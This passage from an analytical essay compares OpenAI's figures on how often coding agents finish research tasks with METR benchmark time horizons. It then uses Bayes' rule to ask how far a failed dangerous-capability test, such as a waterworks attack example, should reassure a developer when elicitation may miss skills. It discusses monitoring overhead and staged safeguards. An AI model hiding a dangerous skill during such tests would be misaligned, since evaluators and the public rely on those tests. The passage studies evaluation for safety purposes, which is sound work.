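The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November on how its researchers use coding agents. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours. For work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. The table includes further figures from the same update that iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly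 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* report:

| Type of work (categories may overlap) | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

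The lowest figure is for programming, which developers train models on more than almost anything else. A task can resemble a model's training in content and still be hard in a real company, where the codebase is large and the requirements are unwritten. Lee points out that the goals of a task at work may also change along the way.

Naam estimates from these data, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that agents complete tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% reliability at OpenAI, and about nine minutes at Google. He uses these task lengths to calculate his factors of 33 and 41 between benchmark estimates and company figures. He also argues that the gap is growing.

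Naam accepts that benchmark scores have grown but doubts that they describe real work. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, discusses Naam's chart and quotes an opposing critic who says that several independent measures of capability all show rapid exponential growth, which doesn't address Naam's doubt. METR (2026) concedes part of Naam's case. Its staff mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could favour the kinds of task on which models are about to improve. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

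One better reply to Naam than the trend lines is that the two sets of human times aren't comparable. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would by itself reduce his factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

Another is that the result depends heavily on the reliability he chose. METR's curve for success against task length can be fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range:

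| Reliability | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. At 80% reliability, it barely grew. The fit is rough, especially at 80%, because it extends far below the shortest tasks in the data. But it suggests that Naam and his critics can both be partly right, because agents are succeeding at longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A company needs that dependability if it wants to stop checking an agent's work, but an attacker doesn't need it if they can try again and can tell when an attack has worked.

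OpenAI warns that part of the rise in its agents' success rate on research tasks may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers stopped delegating tasks that agents usually failed, and understate it if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

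Figures from real work also depend on how the agents were elicited. A busy researcher may write a vague request and take over as soon as the agent stalls. Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and finds his conclusions hold, but he can't know what the same agents would have done with a carefully built harness.

A low rate of finished tasks also doesn't mean that the agents are of little help. Infobae also reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They preferred it even though its agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The *Preparedness Framework* uses a similar comparison to define its High level for AI self-improvement, an effect like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. In the waterworks example, an evaluator who tests only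 whether the model can complete the attack alone would miss this kind of help.

### The costs of each error

How much a low score should reassure a developer depends on how often its evaluators would miss a skill that is there. Suppose that before the test they saw a 20% chance that the model could take over a waterworks. If the model lacks the skill, it is bound to fail. If it has the skill, it still fails with probability *m*, because of poor elicitation. After a failed test, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it has the skill as

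0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8).

| Chance of missing the skill (*m*) | Chance that the model has it after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |

If the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without precautions is 50 times the cost of the precautions, they are worth taking whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Low scores would then justify skipping them only if the elicitation was very thorough. If the harm is 10 times the cost, elicitation that misses a quarter of dangerous skills is good enough to justify skipping them.

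Evaluators can use experiments with deliberately hidden skills to estimate *m*, the chance that a model fails a test despite having the capability, but the estimate is probably too low for unfamiliar tasks. If evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and *m* could be anywhere from 25% to 90%, a failed test lowers that chance to somewhere between 6% and 18%, which may not change their decision.

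Overestimating a model also does harm. The same model could help the waterworks' engineers find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Safeguards use computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. After enough false alarms, people may stop acting even on correct warnings.

The effects of overestimating a model are easier to reverse than those of underestimating it. A developer that was too cautious can relax its restrictions after better tests. If it underestimated the model, it can add restrictions to a version that it hosts, but it can't undo harm that has already happened or recall a model that people have downloaded.

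Timing matters more for a successor. A developer that relies on today's low scores may have to build protections while a dangerous successor is already in use inside the company. If it prepares for a dangerous model and the successor is harmless, it has spent the money early but may still need the protections a generation later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, now describes safeguards for every stage, starting with isolated environments during research. Developers can put such safeguards in place before they know how the successor will score.
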